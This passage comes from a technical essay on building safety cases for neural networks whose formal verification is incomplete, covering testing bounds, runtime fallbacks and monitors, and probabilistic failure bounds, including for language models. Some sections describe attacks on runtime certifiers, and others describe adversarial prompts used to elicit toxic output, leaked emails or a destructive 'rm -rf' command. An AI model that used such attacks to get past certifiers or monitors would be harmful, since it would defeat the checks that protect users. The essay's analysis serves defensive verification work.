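With 3,000 failure-free tests in the region, the bound is one in a thousand, compared with about one in twenty for the 60 that ordinary testing would have put there. The bound covers only inputs that reach the region, so a claim about the whole system also needs an estimate of how often inputs reach it. The 95% confidence means that if p were above the bound, the probability of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

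The sample has to come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in real use, restricted to the unresolved region. The simplest way to get one is to draw inputs from recorded or simulated use and keep those that fall in the region. If 2% do, 3,000 tests take about 150,000 draws. If the region is defined by input ranges, the engineer can check whether an input belongs by comparing its values with those ranges. If it is defined by neuron states, the engineer can run the network on the input and see which neurons are on.

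Tests can easily fail to be independent. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from one drive count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The developer also needs a reliable way to tell whether each output was acceptable. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the network, they must restart the test count and redo the proof, because the new network may have a different unresolved region.

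Even with a perfect sample, testing falls well short of the strictest requirements. Bounding the failure probability at one in a billion per input would take three billion independent tests without a failure. A small network could process that many inputs, but few developers have that many independent inputs from real use, and a simulator would have to reproduce rare conditions very accurately.

For local robustness, the engineer also has to decide what "real use" means. If the disturbances come from sensor noise, the engineer can measure the noise to get a distribution. If they come from an attacker, no such distribution exists, and the attacker will choose the one input in a million that fails. A low failure rate under random noise therefore offers little protection against an attacker.

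### Why failed attacks are not a sample

The same formula does not apply to attacks, so 3,000 failed attempts do not bound the failure probability at one in a thousand, even though each attack, unlike a random test, is aimed at causing a failure.

Suppose an unresolved region has one input, x, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in use. The margin is 0.2 + 0.5x, but once x exceeds 0.98 an extra neuron switches on and subtracts 100 × (x − 0.98). The margin is then negative for every x above about 0.987, so the network fails on 1.3% of inputs. A gradient attack that starts at 0.5 follows the slope down to x = 0, where the margin is 0.2, and stops there. Repeating the attack 3,000 times from the same point gives the same result each time. Applied to those attacks, the formula would give a bound of 0.1%, less than a tenth of the true failure rate, whereas 3,000 random tests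 would find about 39 failures.

The formula fails because an attack selects inputs using the network's slopes rather than how often those inputs occur in use. Each step also depends on the previous ones, so counting steps separately inflates n. But a developer can get both kinds of evidence from one campaign by drawing each starting point independently from the restricted profile and recording the network's output there before the attack begins. Only the starting points count towards n, and the attack steps serve as an additional search.

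SobolBox, another tool in the 2026 competition, does not sample at random either. It spreads its test points evenly over the input space, then uses optimisation to look for worse ones nearby. If the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" in the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. A safety case should not record such verdicts as proofs, and quantifying confidence in them would require measuring how often they are wrong.

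### When a region is hard to prove and hard to test

Critics of targeted testing can reply that tests may be weakest where proof fails. Subproblems often stay undecided because many of their neurons could be on or off. The margin then changes slope many times within the region, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the margin a short distance away. And if the verifier has already run an attack, any remaining violations are ones the attack missed. Christakis and colleagues saw a similar effect in software. When they steered Pex towards unverified executions, it reached its time limit for solving path conditions on 24 methods, up from 11, although it reached its limits on the number of runs and branches less often.

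This objection holds for gradient attacks but is much weaker for random tests. Running a network on one input takes the same time however loose the verifier's bounds are, and the derivation of 3/n doesn't use gradients. Queries that a verifier can't decide are also not always hard to test. In König's experiment, other tools found violations in most of the queries that one verifier had left undecided.

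The combination still misses violations that are both rare in use and in places the gradient doesn't lead to. Suppose a network with five inputs fails only in one corner of the input space, which spans 5% of each input's range. The corner makes up about one part in 3.2 million of the space, so 3,000 evenly distributed random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. A gradient-based attack will find it only if the gradient leads there. This matters little if the inputs in use are also evenly distributed, since they will almost never fall in the corner, but it matters more if an attacker knows about the corner and can choose inputs from it every time.

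A developer can check how good a search is by training a copy of the network to fail in a small, known part of the unresolved region and then running the search without revealing where. If the search misses most of these planted violations, it deserves little weight when it finds nothing in the real network. Finding them is weaker evidence about the search than missing them, because real violations may be harder to find.

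Running the verifier for longer is sometimes a better use of time than testing. Irfan and colleagues settled every leftover box this way, and no number of tests would have established as much. Targeted testing is most useful when the remaining subproblems multiply faster than the verifier can close them, or when a quick attack might reveal a violation and avoid a long proof attempt that could never succeed.

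## The case for covering the gap at run time

If a system never uses a network's output in the unresolved region, its safety case does not have to show that the output is safe there. The developer records where the proof succeeded, checks each input against that record during operation, and uses something other than the network when the input falls outside it. An unknown verdict then increases memory use or computing time, or reduces performance.

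### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

ACAS Xu originally took its advisories from lookup tables of about 4 GB, which is more than most avionics hardware can hold. Neural networks need far less memory, but they sometimes give a different advisory from the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the two. The network gives the advisory wherever a verifier has proven that it agrees with the table, and an extract from the table, called the safety net, gives it everywhere else. They built the system in four steps:

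1. Fix the speeds of both aircraft and consider only encounters in which they have already lost vertical separation. Divide the intruder's distance, bearing and heading into 304,000 boxes whose corners are entries in the table. (Letting both speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million.)
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box. For 87% of the boxes there is only one.
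3. Ask a verifier whether the network could give any other advisory anywhere in the box. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can only answer "holds" or "unknown", took about 15 minutes. Two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network, on the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided.
4. Store every box without a proof in the safety net. In operation, a check module looks there first and calls the network only if the input is not in a stored box.

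The last step treats a counterexample and an unknown verdict alike, because the table takes over in both cases. If the team had skipped the slow verifiers, more boxes would have gone into the safety net. The system would have needed more memory, but the guarantee would have been the same.

Each stored box takes 24 bytes, so the size of the safety net indicates how many boxes lacked a proof. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kB for each of the two networks they selected, and 974 kB for an earlier network design. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 162 kB and 39 kB for what appear to be the same two networks. The two papers' figures are hard to reconcile, but even 162 kB is only 6,750 boxes, so the proofs cover at least 97.8% of the boxes for the selected networks, compared with about 87% for the earlier design.

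The guarantee applies to one pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues argue that this pair is usually the worst case, but that is not enough for a safety case covering other speeds. The group later applied assurance-case patterns to ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. Slides by Pagetti (2023) still present the safety net as the backup where the networks replicate the table poorly.

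### How much memory the hybrid saves

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built an open-source version for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified systems from the closed-loop analyses. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid, rather than using a verifier, and stored the points where the advisory was wrong. In operation, their system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so there are finitely many points to check and no unknown verdicts.

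| Design | Network gives the correct advisory on | Networks | Safety net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% of grid points | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% of grid points | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Rounding loses precision, because the original tables interpolate between grid points. If the 41 bearings in the HorizontalCAS grid are evenly spaced, rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes the same kind of rounding for ACAS Xu and cites simulations in which advisories from the nearest grid point still avoided collisions effectively.

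Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, a much larger system than the ones they compressed. The HorizontalCAS grid has about 2.15 million points, so a plain list of advisories in grid order, at one byte each, would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half as much as the hybrid. For VerticalCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, but the list could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

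An exact alternative also exists for the full ACAS Xu tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes how to convert each table into a network of yes-or-no questions about the input's binary digits and merge identical parts. The result gives the same advisory as the table for every entry. It takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original and, by the researchers' estimate, at least 65 MB for neural networks with a safety net.

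The diagrams store only the best advisory, but with several intruders ACAS Xu combines the scores of all the advisories, so it still needs the full tables. The hybrids don't solve this problem either. Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks on the best advisory alone, and the proofs by Damour and colleagues cover which advisory ranks first, not its score. The hybrid shows how to make a safety argument for a partly proven network, but it is weak evidence that collision avoidance needs such a network.

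### What the developer has to prove

The general scheme tests whether an input lies in the unresolved region and, if it does, switches control from the network to a fallback. The safety case needs separate evidence for the test, the switch and the fallback, as well as sound proofs for the region where the network stays in control.

The membership test must never classify an unresolved input as proven, though mistaking a proven input for an unresolved one only causes an unnecessary switch. The test must therefore treat inputs on a boundary, or outside every box, as unresolved. It must also allow for sensor error, because an aircraft measured just inside a proven box may really be in the one next to it. For boxes, the test is a few comparisons, simple enough to verify as ordinary software.

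The switch has to select the fallback whenever the test requires it, and default to it if the test crashes or takes too long. ACAS X updates its advisory once a second, so the test and the fallback must both finish within that second. Christensen and colleagues' two hybrids did so easily on an ordinary workstation processor, averaging 20 and 46 millionths of a second per input, but a safety case would need the worst-case time on the aircraft's own hardware.

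The fallback has to be safe from every state in which it might take over. In the ACAS Xu design, the fallback is the table that defines what counts as correct. The network matches the table in the proven boxes, so a closed-loop analysis like Julian and Kochenderfer's could in principle examine the table alone.

However, a reference table is not automatically safe, and a network proven to agree with it will share any mistakes in it. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for ACAS Xu and verified on some of its networks. Four of the ten fail on at least one of the five tables. Either the tables are wrong in those situations or the properties require the wrong behavior, and the paper leaves open which. Irfan and colleagues also found that a lookup table had a weaker separation guarantee than the networks meant to replace it.

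### How often the fallback is in control

Let q be the probability that an input in use falls in the unresolved region. If the membership test is exact, the fallback is in control for a share q of the inputs. If the test also sends a share r of the proven inputs to the fallback by mistake, the total is

q + r(1 − q)

The probability has to come from the operational profile, because the region's share of the input space can be very misleading. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, Boniol and colleagues found that it matches the table on 97.76% of the entries that advise no turn but on only 57.44% of those that advise one. Suppose that 95% of inputs in use need no turn, that inputs of each kind are spread like the table's entries, and that the fallback takes over exactly where the two disagree. The fallback then makes

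0.95 × 2.24% + 0.05 × 42.56% ≈ 4.3%

of all decisions, but about 43% of the decisions in which the aircraft has to turn. A reviewer who saw only the first figure could conclude that the fallback hardly matters.

Fallback time also comes in stretches, because successive inputs are similar. At one decision a second, a q of 0.2% means an average of 7.2 seconds of fallback per hour, but an aircraft might fly for weeks without entering the region and then spend a whole encounter there. If the fallback is a different controller instead of the network's own reference, the developer also has to show that switching back and forth near the boundary is safe.

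### Verifying each input as it arrives

The ACAS Xu design needs a map of the whole input space, made in advance. An alternative is to run the verifier during operation, on a small neighbourhood around each new input. If the verifier proves local robustness in that neighbourhood, the system uses the network's label. Otherwise the system abstains and hands over to the fallback. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) points out that proving local robustness around a fixed set of inputs guarantees nothing about inputs outside that set, which is the reason for checking each new input.

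*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) states that a successful proof assures the system that nobody manipulated the input, but the proof shows only that any manipulation within the permitted distance did not change the label. The label can still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original image and every image near it.

The two certified CIFAR-10 networks from the VNN-COMP organisers' comparison give an idea of how often such a system would abstain. The smaller network's certified accuracy was 17.5 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy, so the system would abstain on 17.5% of all images even though the network had labelled them correctly. For the wider network, the figure would be 25.1%. The errors that get through are harder to count, because the verifier might certify some or all of the wrong labels, which the smaller network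 gave to 16.46% of the images and the wider one to 14.63%.

Those results also came from runs with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving vehicle. A run-time verifier has to be much faster and will usually prove less. DeepPoly took 15 minutes for 304,000 boxes, or about 3 milliseconds per box, which would fit into a one-second cycle unless the aircraft's hardware were very much slower. Most of the boxes that needed Reluplex or Planet would end in abstention.

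The verifier is now part of the safety-critical system, and a bug can make it release a label it should have withheld. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that attackers can exploit errors in earlier run-time certifiers. Some of these certifiers used power iteration to approximate how much a layer can magnify a change in its input, and the approximation can be too low. Suppose a network's margin can fall by at most 5 for each unit of change in the input, but the certifier calculates 4. For a disturbance of 0.1, it would accept any margin above 0.4, although only margins above 0.5 are safe. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the implementation is sound.

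### Monitors of internal activations

Many runtime monitors check the network's neurons instead of comparing inputs with a proof. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early version. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network and records which neurons in a chosen layer are on for each class. The monitor then warns if the pattern for a new image differs from all the recorded ones by more than a set number of neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that records bounds on neurons' values and warns when too many values fall outside those bounds.

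These monitors detect inputs that are unlike the training data, which are not necessarily the inputs that lack a proof. An image that resembles the training data can easily lie in an unresolved region. For the wider network, the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which come from the same source as the training data. A monitor that warned on 0.125% of such images would miss more than 99% of the timeouts, even if every warning was for an image that timed out. An unfamiliar input can also lie in a region where the property is proven, and a warning there is unnecessary for that property.

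*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) reports a laboratory test on a network that steers a vehicle by choosing waypoints from camera images. An ordinary activation monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images. A version designed to tolerate small changes to the training images reduced the measured rate to 0.125%, and detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, false alarms would fall from about 223 an hour to 45, which is still a lot if each one stops the vehicle. Some monitors gave no false alarms, but they also raised few warnings of any kind.

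A developer can still use neuron states to find unproven inputs if the monitor compares those states with the verifier's undecided subproblems and not with a record of the training data. Such a monitor is a membership test and has to meet the same standard of proof as any other. An activation monitor is useful alongside it to warn that the system has left the conditions for which its developers designed and tested it.

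### New images and missing fallbacks

Covering the gap at run time works best when a network has few inputs and the engineer knows a safe action for every situation. Dividing three inputs into 40 intervals each gives 64,000 boxes, which a verifier can check in minutes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and even splitting each one in half would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

Researchers therefore verify image classifiers around individual test images, but the verified regions are not useful in operation. A new photograph will almost never match a test photograph to within 2/255 in every pixel, so a test for membership in those regions would send practically every new image to the fallback, including images much like ones for which the proof succeeded. This means that 66% certified accuracy on a test set does not imply that the network could stay in control 66% of the time under this scheme. Only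 verifying each image as it arrives could come close to that, with the delays and abstentions already described.

Some systems also have no safe action to fall back on. In collision avoidance, keeping to the present course may cause the collision. A car can slow down when it cannot certify its reading of a road sign, but if that happens on 17.5% of images at ten images a second, the car will brake almost twice a second, which is dangerous on a motorway. Gates that block the unapproved actions of a language-model agent also depend on inaction being safe.

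People sometimes object that a fallback good enough for the hardest cases might as well run all the time. This is convincing for ACAS Xu, because the exact diagrams are so small. It is less convincing when the fallback is safe but expensive or slow, as a human operator or a speed limit would be. The network is then worth using because it handles the proven inputs better than the fallback does, though this benefit shrinks as q grows.

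An attacker can make q much larger than it is in normal use. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* argues that a system that abstains whenever certification fails can be attacked in a new way, by making certification fail instead of changing the label. Where attacks are possible, the developer therefore has to show that the fallback is safe in continuous use. Stopping at the roadside or calling a remote operator may be safe if a car does it once a month, but not if an attacker can make a thousand cars do it at the same time.

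## The case for bounding failure probability from a partial proof

The probability that an input in use falls in the unresolved region determines how often a fallback takes over. Without a fallback, the same probability is an upper bound on how often the network can fail there. A partial proof can therefore measure the failure probability, with a margin of error set by the probability of the unresolved region.

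Suppose a verifier has proven the property on regions that carry a probability P under the operational profile, and has shown that the network violates it on every input in regions that carry R. (P was a share of queries in the discussion of certified accuracy. Here it is a share of operation.) The network passes throughout the first set of regions and fails throughout the second, so its failure probability F satisfies

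R ≤ F ≤ 1 − P

The width of this interval is q = 1 − P − R, the probability of the unresolved region. If P is 97% and R is zero, the verdict on the whole property is "unknown", but the network fails on at most 3% of inputs in use, which is within a required limit of 5%.

A single counterexample adds nothing to R when the inputs are continuous, because one point has zero probability. A region that contains a counterexample stays unresolved until the verifier separates the failing inputs from the rest.

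### Undecided paths in ordinary software

Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser (2013) set a precedent for this calculation with conventional programs in *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*. They use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of values and records the input conditions that lead to each path through the code. A loop can create endlessly many paths, so the tool stops at a chosen depth. Each path then ends in success, in failure or at the depth limit, and they call the interrupted paths "grey". They count the inputs that satisfy each path's conditions and weight them by a usage profile to calculate the probabilities of success, failure and a grey path, which add up to 1.

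One of their examples is a simplified controller that moves an aircraft flap towards a requested position in steps of 10 units while the wind pushes the flap about. The controller fails if the flap leaves its range of 0 to 15. The last column below is calculated from their figures for weak wind.

| Search depth | Success | Grey | Failure probability lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.7% | 12.4% | 27.9% and 40.3% |
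| 30 | 65.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% and 34.6% |
| 70 | 65.9% | 1.1% | 33.0% and 34.1% |

At depth 500 the figures are the same as at depth 70. Some winds stop the flap from ever reaching its target, so the loop never ends and more computing will not narrow the interval. The designers could probably close the interval by deciding whether an endless loop counts as a failure.

Filieri and colleagues call 1 minus the grey probability the "confidence" of the analysis. It measures the share of use for which the analysis is conclusive, so it is different from statistical confidence.

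A large grey share can also reverse a comparison. When two actuators run at once, the order in which they act affects the result. Filieri and colleagues counted grey inputs as failures and found a success probability of 14.9% for the best order and 0% for the worst. But grey inputs made up 48% of use under the best order and 96% under the worst, so success could be as high as 63% and 96% respectively, and counting grey inputs as successes would have reversed the ranking.

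### How the interval narrows for a neural network

For neural networks, boxes of inputs can take the place of program paths. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe an algorithm that works as follows when the probability of interest is that of failure:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input, and with bounds of 0 and 1 on the failure probability.
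2. Select the undecided boxes that carry the most probability, since settling them would narrow the interval most.
3. Bound the network's margin over each selected box, using the same fast methods as an ordinary verifier.
4. If the margin is positive throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound. If it is negative throughout, add the probability to the lower bound. Discard the box in either case.
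5. Split each remaining box in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The user can stop after any round, because both bounds are valid throughout.

The one-input network on which 3,000 repeated gradient attacks found no failures is a good test of this method. Its input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and it fails above about 0.987. Its true failure probability is 1.31%. The verifier proves the lower half safe after the first split, the range from 0.5 to 0.75 after the second, and so on. After six splits, only the range from 0.984 to 1 is undecided, so the failure probability is at most 1.56%. After the seventh, the verifier has also proved that the network fails on everything above 0.992, so the failure probability is at least 0.78%. An eighth split raises this lower bound to 1.17%.

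Real networks take longer. Boetius and colleagues applied the algorithm to ACAS Xu networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. They measured how often three of the networks violate a standard safety property when all inputs are equally likely:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time another tool needed for the exact rate |
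|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For N4,3, running the algorithm 360 times as long made the interval only about four times narrower. But a user often only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If the requirement had been a violation rate below 3%, ten seconds would have been enough to tell whether N4,3 met it, whereas computing the exact rate took almost nine hours.

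The number of inputs seems to limit this method more than the number of neurons. In another experiment, with census data, Boetius and colleagues verified a fairness property of networks with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each, but the network with eight inputs exceeded the one-hour limit. Adding neurons, up to 10,000 in a single layer, made little difference. The researchers caution that the larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so the boundary between the networks' two answers may not have become more complicated.

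Leading verifiers split on neuron states rather than inputs, but this creates regions with slanted sides, whose probability takes a lot of computation to calculate. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes an algorithm that splits this way while maintaining lower and upper bounds on the overall probability. The algorithm stops as soon as either bound is enough to determine whether the probability meets a required threshold.

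### The same interval for a language model

A language model usually generates text at random, so even a single prompt has a failure probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds this probability by exploring the tree of possible responses. Each run of the model, or forward pass, gives the exact probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The method always extends the most probable unfinished response. An automatic check, called an oracle, tests whether each complete response is acceptable.

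In their toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the oracle rejects anything containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. The first pass gives `ls` a probability of 60%, `echo` 15%, `rm` 12%, and smaller shares to the rest. After eight passes, the acceptable complete responses are `ls -la` at 30%, `ls` at 18% and `echo ~` at 10%, while `rm -rf /home`, which deletes files, is at 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the model's probability of failure is between 9% and 42%. Rejecting a response as soon as `rm` or `chmod` appears would have saved three passes and raised the lower bound from 9% to 17%.

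This method runs the network instead of approximating its internal calculations, so it can handle far larger networks than the ones in ACAS Xu. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, taking about two minutes per prompt on two of the three tasks. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the method bounded Llama-3.3-70B's probability of giving an acceptable response between 2.2% and 23.7% on average. With the same limit on forward passes, a sampling method that adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws could only bound it between 1.1% and 97.2%. The sampling method's range was wider because random samples keep repeating the most probable responses, and repeats add no information.

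Many prompts still ended without an answer. In a task about insecure code, which tested whether the model fails more than 10% of the time, the interval included that threshold for 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model. The responses were also very short, at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of responses to explore grows quickly with length. The bounds apply only to the prompts tested and to one sampling setting, and any mistakes the oracle makes carry over into them.

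In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a sound lower bound on the probability of harmful output, which they report is useful even when that probability is extremely small. This bound raises R but leaves P at zero. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, a lower bound alone can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

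### Combining a partial proof with tests

The upper bound 1 − P assumes that the network fails on every unresolved input. Testing can replace that assumption with a measurement. If p is the probability of failure on an input within the unresolved region, then

F = R + q × p

Suppose that nothing is refuted, that the unresolved region carries 2% of operation, and that 3,000 representative tests inside it all pass. By the 3/n rule from targeted testing, p is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. The overall failure probability is then at most

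2% × 0.1% = 0.002%

or one in 50,000. Testing without any proof would need about 150,000 failure-free tests to reach this bound.

How much work this saves depends on where the test inputs come from and how expensive each test is. Collecting 3,000 inputs in the unproved region from normal use would take about 150,000 draws. For a small network with an automatic check, testing all 150,000 would take little time and give the same bound, so the developer might as well do that. The proof saves more when each test is expensive, such as one run on aircraft hardware, because 147,000 of the draws need no test. It saves even more if a simulator can generate inputs directly in the unproved region, with the same relative frequencies as in normal use. In that case, 150,000 failure-free tests would bound the overall failure probability at 0.00004%.

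The 2% may itself be an estimate. If the developer measures it on a separate sample of 150,000 inputs, both figures can be wrong, and a combined claim at 95% confidence must allow for both errors. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally between the two figures raises the bound from 0.002% to about 0.0025%.

In *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues combine analysis and sampling in a related way for ordinary programs. They sample symbolic paths at random because analysing all of them would take too much computing.

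The example depends heavily on the tests finding no failures. In the ACAS Xu results, the exact rates imply that between a third and a half of the region still unresolved after an hour violates the property, so a handful of random tests there would find failures. This is unsurprising for networks that do have violations, because splitting removes the boxes that lie wholly on one side of the boundary between passing and failing inputs, and the boxes that remain tend to straddle it.

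The tests would still be useful for estimating how much of the region fails. For N4,9, the refuted boxes account for 0.08% and the unresolved ones for 0.21%. If about a third of the tests in the unresolved boxes failed, the estimate would be 0.08% + 0.07% = 0.15%, which matches the exact rate that another tool took more than 12 hours to compute.

For a bound of one in a billion per input, the partial proof reduces the number of failure-free tests needed from three billion to 60 million, which is still far more than most developers can run. With only 3,000 tests, the bound would hold only if the unproved region accounted for at most one millionth of the inputs in operation.

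### What the bound depends on

The proof has to be sound for the network as the system runs it, including rounding errors. If a bug in the verifier hides failures on 1% of operation, the true failure probability is at least 500 times the 0.002% bound. Tests in the proven region are therefore worth some effort, even though they cannot tighten the bound. Rounding can also affect the probability calculation itself. Boetius and colleagues do not account for this, although they say their method could be extended to do so.

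The developer also needs an operational profile precise enough to give each region a probability. The algorithm for boxes works when there is a formula for the probability of any box, and such formulas exist for independent inputs and for many models of dependent inputs. A developer may be able to fit such a model when the inputs are a handful of sensor readings, but nobody has a reliable formula for the distribution of photographs that a car's camera will take.

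A statistical estimate is the usual substitute. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each cell and how often inputs fall there in use, and combine the two into a probability of misclassification per input. Their result comes with a confidence level because both quantities are estimates.

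The tests inside the unresolved region must be representative of the same profile, as the 3/n rule already requires.

### Attackers, changing conditions and volume

A low bound on the failure probability, like a run of random tests without failures, offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the input. The proof still holds for any input inside the proven region, even if an attacker chose it, but the probabilities no longer apply. A safety case that must consider attackers therefore needs complete proofs for the inputs they can reach, or a defence that does not depend on failures being rare.

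This problem affects the bounds for language models less, because an attacker can choose the prompt but normally cannot choose which response the model samples. But the attacker can repeat the request. If a prompt produces a forbidden response 9% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 61% chance of producing at least one.

Wadhwa and colleagues also try to account for the choice of prompt, by sampling 300 prompts from a collection of requests combined with adversarial instructions. In a task about leaking private email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that, for each model, at least 42% of those combinations cause failure more than 10% of the time. They count unresolved prompts as not risky, which is cautious when the claim is that a model is dangerous, but a safety case would have to count them as risky. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, 54 of the 300 prompts were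 risky, 142 were safe and 104 were unresolved, so the risky share of the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 53%. In both cases, the result covers only the kinds of attack in the collection.

Normal use can also change, so a bound calculated for one group of users may not hold for another. Filieri and colleagues analysed a faulty program that stores numbers in a tree and sometimes fails when it deletes one. They calculated reliabilities between 99.17% and 100% for the same code, depending on how often users deleted numbers and the order in which the numbers arrived.

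But a new profile does not invalidate the proof. The developer can keep the same proven regions and recalculate their probabilities, which is usually much faster than running the verifier again. A new profile can more easily invalidate the test results. Suppose the unresolved region grows from 2% to 10% of operation. If the inputs within it keep the same relative frequencies, the combined bound rises from 0.002% to 0.01%. If those frequencies also change, the old tests no longer support the 0.1% figure, and the developer can rely only on the proof's bound of 10%. A system that checks whether each input lies in a proven region can detect growth in the unresolved region early, but it may not detect changes in the frequencies within that region.

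Researchers also often report the share of the input space that violates a property, as in the ACAS Xu table, and readers can mistake this for the probability of failure. The two are equal only if every input is equally likely, and real aircraft encounters are not spread evenly over all distances, angles and speeds. If each of five inputs stays within half of its range in use, and is evenly spread there, real inputs fall in one thirty-second of the space. The violations could all lie in that part, so the 0.29% upper bound for N4,9 would allow a failure probability of up to 9.3%.

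Counting program paths can be even more misleading. Filieri and colleagues analysed a model of NASA software that decides whether to abort a spacecraft's ascent. About one path in nine led to an abort, but with all inputs equally likely, the probability of an abort was only about two in 100 million. Giving two of the 36 inputs bell-shaped distributions instead raised that probability by about 40%. Without a usage profile, a developer can report the share of the input space that violates the property, but should label it as a volume, not a probability.

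### Why a sampling guarantee is a different claim

Statistical methods can bound a failure probability without proving anything about individual inputs. Boetius and colleagues compare their proven bounds with those of ε-ProVe, a tool that draws samples and gives an upper bound at 99.9% confidence. For the network N4,9, ε-ProVe's bound reached 0.73% in 20 seconds, while the proven bound was still 1.55% after a minute. For the other two networks, the proven bound was tighter after ten seconds than ε-ProVe's was after about a minute.

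If the software is correct and the profile is right, the proven bound is certainly true, but the sampled bound can still be false because the sample may have been unlucky. A regulator who accepted 1,000 independent claims at 99.9% confidence should be prepared for about one of them to be wrong.

Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach guarantees to a model's outputs, is also statistical. It uses a separate set of examples with known answers to decide how many candidate answers the model must give for the right one to be among them, say, 90% of the time. The 90% is an average over new inputs from the same source as the examples. The method does not identify any region where the model is always right, so a developer cannot use it to decide where the model may operate without a fallback.

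Sampling works even for systems that no verifier can handle, because the number of tests needed for a given bound does not depend on the number of inputs or neurons. The developer must, however, be able to draw independent samples from real use. For language models, Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals (a standard way to bound an unknown proportion from a random sample) alongside their sound lower bounds.

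The combined result is a statistical claim, even though a proof covers 98% of operation in the example. A safety case should therefore report two figures. Given the operational profile, the proof shows that the network fails on at most 2% of inputs in use, and the tests lower that bound to 0.002% at 95% confidence.

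## The case for updating confidence on an undecided property

A safety case sometimes depends on a single yes-or-no property, such as the requirement that an ACAS Xu network never selects "no turn needed" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. If the verifier leaves that property undecided, an assessor can still estimate the probability that the network violates it by applying Bayes' rule to the track records of verifiers and attacks on similar properties.

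### From three rates to a probability

The calculation needs three quantities:

- π, the prior, is the share of similar properties that the network violates.
- s is the share of violations for which the search finds a counterexample. The search includes any attack built into the verifier.
- c is the share of true properties that the verifier proves.

If the verifier is sound and its counterexamples are valid, an unknown verdict can arise in only two ways. Either the network violates the property and the search missed it, which has probability π(1 − s), or the property holds and the verifier failed to prove it, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − c). The probability that an undecided property is violated is

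π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

The table below applies this to 1,000 properties, using invented numbers. The network violates 14.2% of the properties, and the search finds 95% of the violations.

| Share of true properties the verifier proves | Proven | Refuted | Undecided but true | Undecided and violated | Chance that an unknown verdict hides a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 772 | 135 | 86 | 7 | 7.6% |
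| 95% | 815 | 135 | 43 | 7 | 14.2% |
| 99% | 849 | 135 | 9 | 7 | 45% |

An unknown verdict should worry the assessor more when the verifier is better. Every row uses the same network, which has seven hidden violations. A better verifier proves most of the harmless properties that a weaker one would leave undecided, so the violations make up a larger share of the properties still undecided.

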